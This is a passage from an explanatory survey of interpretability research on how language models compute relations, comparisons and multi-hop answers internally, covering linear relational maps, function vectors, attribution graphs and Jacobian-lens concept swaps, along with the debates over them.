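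loss = −Σₜ log p(sₜ | a₀ … aₜ)

This rewards a model for having the full state ready at every position. Ordinary text rarely requires that, and a model trained on it can often delay computing the state until it is needed. The small models differ from the pretrained ones in both their task and their training, so these experiments cannot separate the two explanations. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language.

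One result suggests that a pretrained model can keep a partial record of swaps. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave Gemma 4 26B histories with two swaps, then replaced its internal vectors at the last swap with vectors from a history in which an earlier operation was different. The model's answers about locations moved towards the other history's outcome in 28 to 59 percent of questions, depending on the condition, compared with 13 to 39 percent for a sham replacement. Its answers about the earlier operation were still correct, so the replacement had affected the locations it gave without affecting how it read the text.

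The vectors at the last swap therefore seem to carry some of the result of the earlier swap, which would not be necessary if the model waited for the question before working out the result. The effect is modest and comes from one model, whose tracking broke down at three or more swaps. When Dai and Fan let the model reason in writing, it went back over the history and undid the change in 38 of 39 cases.

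## How does a model turn one property into another?

A text that says a rabbit and a sock have swapped boxes still contains the answer to where each one is, but the prompt "The capital of France is" doesn't contain its answer, so the model has to get from France to Paris using its weights. The vector at "France" might already contain Paris, as the vector at "Jordan" contains basketball, and then the model only has to pick it out. Otherwise, some later component has to compute Paris from a representation of France. Only the second would be a transformation, and the two are hard to tell apart.

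### A linear approximation

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, treated the whole step as a function F. Its input s is the vector at the last token of the subject's name in a middle layer. Its output o is the vector at the end of the prompt after the last layer. Many layers of attention and MLPs lie between the two, but for a given relation, such as country to capital, the team proposed that

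o = F(s) ≈ Ws + b

where W is a matrix and b is a constant vector. Mathematicians call a function of this form affine. The team did not train W. They took it from the model's own derivative, which records how much each number in the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. For a known subject s₀,

W = ∂F/∂s at s₀

b = F(s₀) − Ws₀

They averaged W and b over eight subjects and applied the result to new ones.

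A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that F(x, y) = (xy, y + 3) and that France is at (2, 1), so its output is (2, 4). At that point, W has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and b is (−2, 3). The same W and b then give approximate outputs for other countries:

| Country | s | Approximation, Ws + b | Exact output, F(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | (2, 1) | (2, 4) | (2, 4) |
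| Japan | (2.2, 1.1) | (2.4, 4.1) | (2.42, 4.1) |
| Peru | (4, 3) | (8, 6) | (12, 6) |

The approximation is good for Japan, whose values are close to France's, but poor for Peru, because F multiplies x by y and no affine function can do that. It could still count as a success for Peru, because Hernandez and colleagues only checked whether the map and the model gave the highest score to the same token, and (8, 6) and (12, 6) might both give the highest score to "Lima". They call the share of matches "faithfulness".

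They also ran the map backwards to test whether the model's answer depends on what the map reads. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took the output o′ for Cat Stevens, a guitarist, and changed Davis's vector by

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

In the invented example, changing France's output to Japan's requires a Δs of (0.22, 0.1). This moves France to (2.22, 1.1), almost exactly where Japan is. In GPT-J, such edits produced the intended answer 81 percent of the time, averaged over relations.

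### Which relations fit

The team tested 47 relations, using only facts that GPT-J got right. In 48 percent of the relations, the map agreed with the model for most subjects. These are the scores for four prompts:

| Prompt | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|
| The superlative form of … is | 93% | 97% |
| The capital of … is | 84% | 94% |
| … plays the sport of | 78% | 90% |
| … works professionally as a | 41% | 55% |

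Linear methods failed most clearly on the relation between a company and its chief executive. GPT-J named the right person for 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6 percent of the time. The relations with the worst results were mostly those whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there are too many possible answers for the model to encode them linearly in a single layer.

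Edits also tend to work better when the model has seen the facts more often. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) counted how often subjects and objects appeared together in the training data for 25 relations. This count had a correlation of 0.82 with the success of edits. In OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, edits worked almost perfectly once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average, even early in training. Some rarer relations also had good maps, so frequency is not the whole explanation.

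### Retrieval or transformation?

Later work suggests that these maps mostly pick out information that the subject's vector already contains. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues, 2025) applied the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. The maps from occupations, university degrees and personality traits to the gender that people associate with them were interchangeable and scored about 65 percent in any combination. Maps for relations with no property in common did not work on each other's subjects. Christ and colleagues conclude that a map extracts a broad property, such as gender or country, and does not encode a specific relation. They trained their maps on correct answers instead of using the derivative, so their results are better evidence of what a linear map can extract than of what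 the model does.

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) computed the map from derivatives. In OLMo-3-7B, the map agreed with the model for 87.5 percent of capitals but only 7.5 percent of people's fathers. To find out why, they used the neutral prompt "… is known for" to estimate which words each subject's vector makes the model likely to produce. They then checked how highly this estimate ranked the answer the model gave when asked about a relation. Across 28 relations, these rankings correlated with the map's faithfulness at 0.74, although the estimate used no information about the relation. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69.

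They also split each map into a constant part, b, and a part that depends on the subject, Ws. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they combined the constant part of the capital map with the subject part of the largest-city map. The combination gave the right capital for 12 countries, as many as the original capital map did, and the constant part alone gave none. The constant part therefore seems to specify the relation, while the subject part supplies general information about the country.

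This weakens the maps as evidence of transformation. If the subject part of another relation's map works just as well, the matrix is probably not a procedure for turning countries into capitals. An experiment by Hernandez and colleagues also suggests that the answer is already in the subject's vector. They wrote prompts that led GPT-J to repeat false statements, such as that the capital of England is Oslo. GPT-J gave the true answer 2 percent of the time, but the map, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked it first 54 percent of the time.

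*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It predicts that a linear function can extract each of a subject's attributes from the subject's vector, and probes in real models partly confirm the prediction.

A good linear fit does not show how a model gets from s to o. A derivative describes how the output responds to small changes in the input, and many different computations have the same derivative. The successful edits show that the answer depends on the directions the map uses. But an edit that makes Miles Davis's vector resemble Cat Stevens's should produce "guitar" however the model gets from a musician to an instrument.

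The fit can also be misleadingly good, because it is measured only on the first token. When Rohweder and colleagues asked where people had studied, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a map could match the model's output for those people without identifying any university.

A poor fit is also inconclusive. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to reproduce a model's answer probabilities and found linear structure that the derivative method had missed. The results also depended on the model, the layer and the wording of the question.

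### Adding the same vector to every country

The evidence of transformation is better at the end of the prompt. In their 2023 work on vector arithmetic, Merullo and colleagues applied the logit lens to the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium as it answered a question about the capital of Poland. At the final position, "Poland" was the top token up to layer 18, and "Warsaw" replaced it in layer 19. The MLP in layer 19 caused the change by adding a vector to the residual stream.

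To see whether this vector was specific to Poland, they added it in an unrelated context. They gave the model a repeating list, "table mug free China", and stopped just before "China" was due. Nothing in the list suggests capitals, but with the Polish vector in place of the outputs of the last six MLP layers, the model's top token became "Beijing". So for these two countries,

country + v ≈ capital

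with the same v. Across all countries, the intervention raised the right capital from about 10th to 3rd place on average, and to first place in 21 percent of cases. A vector for capitalising words put the right answer first 54 percent of the time, and one for the past tense did so 8 percent of the time. Most failures were cases where the vector had no real effect. In GPT-J, the effects on capitals and past tenses were smaller.

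The study also found that removing the MLP layers barely affected performance on a task that only required the model to copy a colour from the prompt. This suggests that the MLP layers supply information that the prompt doesn't contain.

Adding a vector v is the simplest affine map, in which W leaves the input unchanged. Hernandez and colleagues tried this on their relations, starting from the subject's vector, and it matched the model much less often than the full map did. Addition also can't work for every relation. If the same v turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", adding it twice would change nothing, so v would have to be zero.

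### Vectors that specify an operation

Models can produce opposites, so they must have some other way of representing that operation. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for it in prompts that teach a task by example, such as a list of words and their opposites followed by a new word. They shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer showed a consistent task. Then they replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average output on unshuffled prompts, to see which heads restored the right answer.

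A few heads had most of the effect. Todd and colleagues summed the average outputs of the ten most important heads in GPT-J to get a function vector for the task. They then added this vector about a third of the way through the network, at the last token of a prompt that contained a new word but no examples. This raised GPT-J's accuracy on six tasks, including opposites, capitals and translation, from 5.5 to 57.5 percent, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. These figures cover only words that the models got right when given examples.

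The function vector represents the operation, and the prompt supplies the word to apply it to. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, so it doesn't seem to contain the result. More likely, it determines which operation the subsequent layers carry out. Those layers can compute nonlinear functions, which finding a word's opposite requires.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) limits this account. It found that function vectors also encode the format of the examples. Vectors for the same operation were nearly at right angles when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. When Llama 3.1 70B was given the word "salty", the open-ended vector for opposites raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points, while the multiple-choice vector raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53.

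Opiełka and colleagues also found a different set of heads that represented the operation more consistently. Vectors built from these heads raised "sweet" by 49 and 35 points in the same two conditions. These vectors usually had weaker effects than function vectors when the formats matched, but their effects depended less on format. A model may therefore represent "opposite" in a general way without relying mainly on that representation to do the task.

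*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested 12 tasks in six models and calculated the vectors differently, by subtracting the model's average activity without examples from its average activity with them. Rewording the prompt made little difference on the strongest tasks, so wording seems to matter less than a change from open questions to multiple choice. The unembedding turned even the most effective vectors into incoherent lists of words, which supports the view that they encode an operation rather than its answers.

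In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked even though the logit lens had not found the right answer in any layer of the unsteered model. A nonlinear probe found the answer in five of those ten. Steering can therefore produce an answer that neither method could read beforehand.

### Was Bellman born before Dijkstra?

The mathematician Richard Bellman was born in 1920 and the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra in 1930. To answer this question from memory, a model needs both dates and the relation between them. No map from Bellman's vector alone can be enough, because the answer would be different if the other person were Isaac Newton. Once both birth years, t₁ and t₂, are in the same vector, however, the comparison could be simple:

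score("yes") − score("no") = c(t₂ − t₁), with c > 0

In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) tested whether models answer such questions using the linear directions that encode numeric properties. They asked Llama 3 8B about birth years, death years and latitudes, using only people and places whose values the model knew. With the best prompts, the model correctly answered about 75 percent of the questions about years, but only 56 percent of those about latitude, where guessing would get 50 percent.

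Each value could be predicted from the vector at the last token of the name, and five directions were enough to account for more than 80 percent of the variation in each property. A further experiment tested whether the model uses this information by keeping the first name fixed and shifting the second name's vector along the most important direction. For birth and death years, this changed the model's answer much more often than a shift in a random direction did. For latitude, the difference was small. The effect disappeared about halfway through the network, possibly because the information had already been copied to later tokens by then. Birth-year results were similar in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

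El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that models first extract the two values and then compare them. Their experiment is better evidence for the extraction than for the comparison, because they counted every change between "yes" and "no" without checking whether a later birth year for Dijkstra favours "yes" and an earlier one "no". The direction may not be specific to birth years either, since moving an entity along such a direction also tends to shift its death year.

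Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied the comparison itself in Qwen2.5-7B, using two-digit numbers written in the prompt. The model had to complete sentences such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". They traced the computation through three layers:

1. In layer 13, the vector at each number encodes its size along a direction.
2. In layer 14, an attention head copies the size of the first number to the position of the second. The vector there now contains v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂), where y₁ and y₂ are the numbers, v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ convert each number into a distance along its direction.
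3. MLP neurons in layer 14 compare the numbers within limited ranges, and neurons in layer 15 combine the results into a signal for which number is larger.

Moving the vector within the plane of v₁ and v₂ changed the model's answer predictably, and preventing 12 neurons from responding to this movement greatly weakened the effect. A straight line in this plane separates the cases where the first number is larger from those where the second is, so a linear probe would work well. However, a linear description misses part of the mechanism, because the model reaches its answer through many local comparisons.

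The result of the comparison is a position rather than a number. Patching activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10 made the model answer "3". The patch had carried over "the first number", much like the pointers that models use to find stated facts. As with conflicts between neighbouring characters, an MLP layer can make the comparison because both values are in the same vector. Questions about Bellman and Dijkstra plausibly work this way too, but they require the model to recall the numbers first, which this experiment did not test.

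Models seem to compare less exactly when the numbers have units. To decide between 110 cm and 1.2 m, a model could convert both to metres. In that case, its preference should depend on

log r₁ − log r₂ + log u₁ − log u₂

where r₁ and r₂ are the numbers and u₁ and u₂ are the sizes of their units. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found that this expression accounted for 69 percent of the variation in Qwen3-4B's preferences about metric lengths. For lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, it accounted for only 2 percent. Two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger, accounted for 76 percent of the variation in these close cases. Interventions on the directions for these cues also shifted the model's answers. The model therefore seems to weigh rules of thumb against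 each other, which works well until the two lengths are similar.

### If dogs are daxable, are corgis?

A model can also transfer a property from one entity to another. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024) gave models the statement that dogs are "daxable" and tested whether they extended the property to corgis. The word is invented, so a model can't have learned the answer in training. It has to combine the statement about dogs with what it learned about corgis.

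It could do this by category, since a corgi is a dog, or by similarity, since corgis resemble other dogs. Both methods give the right answer here, but they would give different answers for an unusual member of a category, such as a penguin, which is a bird but not much like most birds. In the four models tested, both category membership and similarity affected the answers, and similarity explained many cases where a model wrongly extended or withheld a property.

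The study then searched for directions in the models' vectors along which swapping values between prompts changed the answer as predicted. These directions reflected both category and similarity, even when the study controlled which examples it used to find them. The models therefore don't seem to simply apply the rule that members of a category inherit its properties. For example, a correct answer about corgis may depend partly on how typical they are as dogs.

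## Do unspoken intermediate conclusions drive the answer?

A model that extends "daxable" from dogs to corgis may rely on a fact the text leaves out, that a corgi is a dog. Many questions also depend on an unstated fact. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could first identify Texas, the unstated "bridge entity" that connects Dallas to Austin, and then use it to get the answer. Or it could have learned to output "Austin" whenever "Dallas" and "capital" appear together, which wouldn't require representing Texas. Researchers test which of these happens by looking for the bridge entity inside the model, replacing it with another one and checking whether the answer changes to match.

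### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so they trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP layers using 30 million features. Only a few of these features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. The team mapped how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the answer, in what they called an attribution graph. They then sorted the features by hand into groups such as "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin".

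In the graph, the "Dallas" features activated the "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" to raise the score of "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut to the answer alongside these two steps. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) likewise models such answers as a mixture of step-by-step reasoning and direct recall.

The graph describes an imitation of Claude, so the team tested it on Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" almost unchanged. The model therefore seems to identify the state separately from working out that it should name a capital.

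In the main test, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features that represented California. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer. Replacements that weren't American states sometimes had to be activated more strongly, perhaps because they fit less naturally into a question about states.

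The result shows that a model can reason through a bridge entity, but not how often it does. The researchers say their graphs gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successful ones.

### The same steps in individual neurons

Training a network to have interpretable features might make the computation look tidier than it is. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoided this problem by tracing the original MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On the Dallas question, 257 neurons contributed more than a set threshold to the scores of the most likely next tokens. Using automatically generated descriptions of what each neuron responds to, they picked out 23 of these neurons and sorted them into six groups: "Dallas", "state", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital"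 and "say Austin". These match the groups that Lindsey and colleagues found in a different model.

Arora and colleagues then multiplied each group's activations by a constant. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Suppressing "Texas", for example, made the model name another state's capital. These effects are better evidence than the match between the two studies, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and knew which groups to expect.

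One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a large effect on its own. For most of 50 similar questions, rescaling its activation to some value between zero and twice its normal level changed the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". We would expect this if the model had already worked out the state and the intervention disrupted only the step from state to capital.

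### The Jacobian lens

Attribution graphs take a lot of work for each prompt. The Jacobian lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* needs just one matrix per layer, and the same matrices work for every prompt. For layer ℓ, the matrix is

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the vector after the last layer at the same or a later position. Hernandez and colleagues used the same kind of derivative for one relation at a time.

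Gurnee and colleagues, who developed the lens at Anthropic, averaged the derivative over many positions and passages. In a single passage, the derivative mixes two things: what a concept generally disposes the model to say, and how the model happens to use the concept there. Averaging keeps mainly the general part. To read a vector h_ℓ, they compute

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. If J_ℓ changed nothing, this would be the logit lens. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction for one token. Moving a vector slightly along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later.

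Another method, the tuned lens, learns to translate a model's intermediate activations into tokens by predicting the model's output, so it is good at predicting the answer but worse at revealing the steps before it. On a prompt with the bridge entity Mars and the answer "red", its top token was already "red" 38 percent of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, whereas the Jacobian lens showed "Mars" first.

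A word in the readout can still mean different things. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding et al., 2026) shows mathematically that the lens estimates an average over the outputs the model is likely to produce, and separates this average into predictions of the next few tokens and predictions of a small number of concepts. "Spider" might therefore appear because the model is about to write the word or because it is using the concept, and only an intervention can show whether the answer depends on the concept.

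### Swapping two coordinates

The intervention exchanges the amounts of two concepts in a vector. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the directions for "spider" and "ant". Then

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The pseudoinverse V⁺ finds how much of each direction the vector h contains, and σ exchanges the two amounts. For example, suppose the "spider" direction is (1, 0, 0), the "ant" direction is (1, 1, 0) and h is (5, 1, 7). This vector consists of

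h = 4 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (1, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 7)

so c is (4, 1). Exchanging the amounts gives

h′ = 1 × (1, 0, 0) + 4 × (1, 1, 0) + (0, 0, 7) = (5, 4, 7)

The 7, which stands for everything else in the vector, stays the same. V⁺ is needed because the two directions overlap. The dot product of h with the "ant" direction is 6, but 4 of that comes from the spider part of the vector. In the real experiments, the researchers made the swap at every token position across a range of layers.

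### From spiders to ants

This swap changed the answer about the web-spinning animal from "8" to "6". Before making it, the researchers used the lens to confirm that "spider" appeared in the middle layers.

The intermediate conclusion can also be in a different language from the question. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger". Swapping these with "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

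The unspoken conclusion can also be a decision. In another prompt, the model had last chosen option A, the outcome had made it happy or sad, and it had to decide whether to repeat the choice or switch. At the end of the prompt, the model's activations contained directions for words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these directions reversed the model's choice in both versions.

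Gurnee and colleagues then tested 50 two-hop factual prompts, replacing each bridge entity with a random one from the same category. They counted a swap as a success only if the answer matching the new entity became the model's top token. Swaps succeeded in 54 percent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent with both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

These swaps might succeed only because the "spider" direction contains some "8" and the "ant" direction some "6", so that swapping them changes the answer directly. If so, the swap should work at the same depth as swapping "8" with "6". In Sonnet 4.5, the researchers found that swapping the bridge entities took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answers. This suggests that the model uses the bridge entity before it has computed the answer.

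*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found similar effects in models that also process images. In 40 cases, the model saw a national flag and answered a question about the country's capital, such as which administrative division contains it. Changing the representation of the country could redirect the answer, and changing the representation of the capital as well gave better control. The study left the answer's own tokens out of the directions it changed, which makes it less likely that the intervention directly changed the answer.

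Some swaps may have failed because the lens has directions only for single tokens, while many meaningful concepts take several, as Barez and colleagues note. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built directions for whole words by averaging the model's vectors at positions immediately before each word. When they used these directions to swap Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* changed from Russian to German. Using the directions for the first token of each name did not produce this change.

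### One concept under sixteen functions

If the "France" direction represents the country in a general way, swapping it with another country's direction should change the answers to many questions. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the "France" and "China" directions on prompts about the country's capital, main language and continent, and each answer changed to the right one for China.

The swap helps test whether models transform a property or retrieve an answer they have already stored. It leaves the rest of the vector unchanged, including any record of "Paris" in other directions, so a model that retrieved that record should still answer "Paris". The change to "Beijing" is therefore better evidence of transformation than a linear map fitted from countries to capitals, although the "China" direction could contain some information about Beijing.

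The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four functions for each category and 12 swaps for each function. The new answer came first in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

At normal strength, 42 of the 48 country swaps worked, but only some of the month swaps, few of the animal swaps and none of the 48 number swaps did. After a failed swap, the model usually gave its original answer, and the new answer often appeared further down the ranking.

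How closely the model's vectors had matched the concept's direction beforehand best predicted whether a swap would work. Countries matched best and number words worst. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other part of its vectors, or the directions for number tokens may be poor matches for its concepts of those numbers. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

### A small part with most of the effect

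The J-space is the set of vectors that can be made by adding together positive amounts of a few lens directions, usually no more than 25. Most of what a model represents lies outside it. To compare the parts inside and outside the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues built representations of bridge entities without using the lens. For China, they averaged the model's vectors over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the bridge entities.

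They split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the variance. They then swapped each part separately in 90 two-hop prompts:

| What the researchers swapped | Trials where the answer followed |
|---|---|
| The lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| The part inside the J-space | 61% |
| The part outside the J-space | 28% |
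| The part outside, while holding the J-space part at its original value | 6% |

The last row suggests that the larger part affects the answer mainly by changing what later layers put into the J-space. Some advantage for the J-space is expected, because the lens picks directions that influence the model's output. But it picks them for their effect on whether the model produces a word such as "China", and in this test they also changed answers to questions about China. A probe could easily learn to recognise China from the larger part, even though that part has much less influence on the answer.

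The researchers also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-hop prompts fell from almost perfect to nearly zero. The model's predictions for ordinary text changed much less.

### Tasks that don't depend on the J-space

In the earlier experiment with Spanish passages, swapping "Spanish" with "French" changed the author the model named but not the language in which it continued the text. The swap also didn't stop the model from detecting a switch from Spanish to French within a passage. Hugging Face suggests that the model has two routes for the same fact, one for automatic language processing and one for reporting the fact or reasoning with it.

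A test with line lengths shows the difference more clearly. To continue a text with fixed-width lines, a model has to keep track of how many characters each line contains. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude the same passage with three different tasks, then swapped every number in the forties with the matching number in the sixties:

| Task | Original result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | Line break in about the right place | No change |
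| State the number of characters in a line | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |

Number words were absent from the J-space when the model only had to continue the text. They appeared when it had to report the count, and at more positions when it had to find the first letter. Across 11 passages, the swap reliably changed the answers about the count but not the line breaks.

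Removing the strongest lens directions had similarly uneven effects across 14 tasks. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage. But its scores on translation, summarisation and analogies fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematics problems dropped much less when it wrote out its reasoning, probably because the written steps replaced some of what it would otherwise have kept in the J-space.

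The researchers call tasks that need the J-space "flexible" and the others "automatic". They suggest that a model uses the J-space when it has to pass an intermediate result to whatever operation the prompt requires, but they can't predict which group a new task will fall into. They also suggest that "automatic" could be defined as independent of the J-space. The claim that automatic tasks bypass the J-space would then be true by definition, so testing it requires a separate way to classify tasks.

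These results limit how far the three-stage hypothesis extends. A model can use the fact that a text isSpanish when choosing every word, without relying on the representation that lets it name the language. Continuing the text might still involve stages, but in directions that the lens can't read. Evidence from questions about a Spanish passage therefore can't establish how the model writes the next Spanish sentence.

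### From concepts to the next word

The content of the J-space also changes with depth. Gurnee and colleagues number Claude's layers from 0 to 100, so layer 50 is halfway through. Before about layer 38, the lens mostly shows noise. It then shows concepts until about layer 92, and after that it mainly shows the next token.

For example, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" across a range of layers, then "edly", the rest of the word, in later layers. In ordinary text, the lens's agreement with the model's next token rose slowly through the middle layers and jumped in the last few.

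Within the middle range of layers, the same concept can have different uses at different depths. The researchers gave the model 63 descriptions that each implied a concept, such as croissants and the Louvre for France, and asked it to name either the concept or something else of the same kind. Erasing "France" in layers 38 to 54 barely affected the model's ability to name it, but made "France" about five times as likely as an answer when the model was supposed to name another country. Erasing it in layers 75 to 92 made "France" less likely in both cases. The earlier representation seems to help the model exclude the concept when the task calls for a different one, while the later representation seems to promote the word as output more directly.

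This is consistent with a readout stage that follows the use of concepts, but the boundaries are approximate. The team chose the upper boundary after looking at the data, and the next token sometimes appears earlier. The lens could also be failing to detect concepts in the early layers, since the average derivative has to connect those layers to a distant final layer.

### Disputes about what the swaps show

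Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the paper. Neel Nanda, who led the athlete study, accepts in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that models store intermediate results during a forward pass. But the review also considers a simpler explanation for some of the two-hop results. Given "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might represent a general "Frenchness" and the need for a capital at the same time, then combine them:

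Frenchness + capital ≈ Paris

The model would then never use France as a step towards Paris. Swapping "France" could still change the answer, because it would also change the Frenchness that "France" and "Paris" share.

Nanda thinks this is unlikely in Claude, because swapping the bridge entity worked better in the middle layers than swapping the answer. But when Nanda and two collaborators repeated the two-hop test on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that their prompts were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris. They reproduced the results across languages but not those on poetry and arithmetic, possibly because of errors in the replication or because Qwen is less capable. The evidence that the model uses the bridge entity before the answer is therefore strongest in Claude, whose weights are not public.

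The comparison with a "global workspace" has attracted most of the other criticism. In the theory of that name, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, assessed the comparison with colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They found many parallels but noted that the model lacks the brain's sustained feedback loops. They also wanted evidence of "ignition", a sudden commitment to one interpretation, and thought that a capacity of about 25 concepts seemed high.

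Anthropic added experiments in response. The researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' starting vectors:

blend = (1 − α)e_B + αe_A

As α rose from 0 to 1, the vectors in early layers moved gradually from country B towards country A. From about layer 38 on, the vectors stayed close to country B and then switched abruptly to country A. The model therefore seems to represent a single entity from about the depth where concepts become readable. For lists of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six words at a time, so many of the 25 active directions probably represent related parts of one idea.

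In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, Erik Hoel argues that experiments on language models are very hard to control and that less humanlike explanations may fit the data better. According to *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, Hoel also objects that the paper drops most of the requirements for a global workspace, keeping only those that naturally accompany the ability to report information, and that the logit lens already finds much of the same structure. In *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, Tait also argues that the J-space is only "workspace-like".

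The paper concedes much of this. It does not claim that Claude has the full architecture of the theory, and it agrees that the logit lens captures much of the structure. But it also reports that swaps along Jacobian lens directions changed answers substantially more often than logit lens swaps in all three Claude models. Whether a model uses "spider" to reach "8" does not depend on what we call the J-space. Hoel's concern about controls does matter here, because a successful swap alone cannot rule out Nanda's alternative. Comparing depths can rule it out, and so far the results have favoured the bridge entity in Claude but not in Qwen.

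## Are the steps of a chain carried out in order?

A model that uses "spider" to reach "8" has to represent "spider" first. In Claude, swapping the bridge entity took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which fits that order. The results from Qwen did not fit it. Results from other models and longer chains also conflict, partly because the studies measured different things.

### The sequential view

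A chain of k hops leads from a starting entity e₀ through one or more bridge entities to the answer e_k. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", e₀ is the song, e₁ is John Lennon and e₂ is Yoko Ono. On the sequential view, the model works out each entity from the previous one and the relation rᵢ between them,

eᵢ = Fᵢ(eᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

and uses a later group of layers for each hop. If ℓ(eᵢ) is the layer where eᵢ first becomes available, then

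ℓ(e₁) < ℓ(e₂) < … < ℓ(e_k)

A layer can use only what earlier layers have produced, so a model that derives Ono from Lennon must identify Lennon first. The facts for later hops must also be available in later layers, although models look up many facts in early layers.

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for each hop separately in LLaMA-2, using 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". For the hop to Stevie Wonder, they applied the logit lens at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and checked whether Wonder's score was higher than when the prompt named a different song. In the best layer, it was higher in 71 percent of cases for the 7B model and 78 percent for the 70B model, where chance is 50 percent.

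To test the hop to Wonder's mother, they calculated whether a small change that raised Wonder's score would also bring the model's predictions closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did so in at most 64 percent of cases for the 7B model and 61 percent for the 70B model. Larger models were better at identifying the singer but no better at using the result. The largest model showed strong signs of both hops for 12 of the 52 question types, but almost none for some others.

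These results are evidence that both hops occur, but not that they occur in order. In the 7B model, the evidence for Wonder was strongest in the last layer, which is too late for another hop. The logit lens reads early layers poorly, so it may have missed an earlier representation of him.

### Patchscopes

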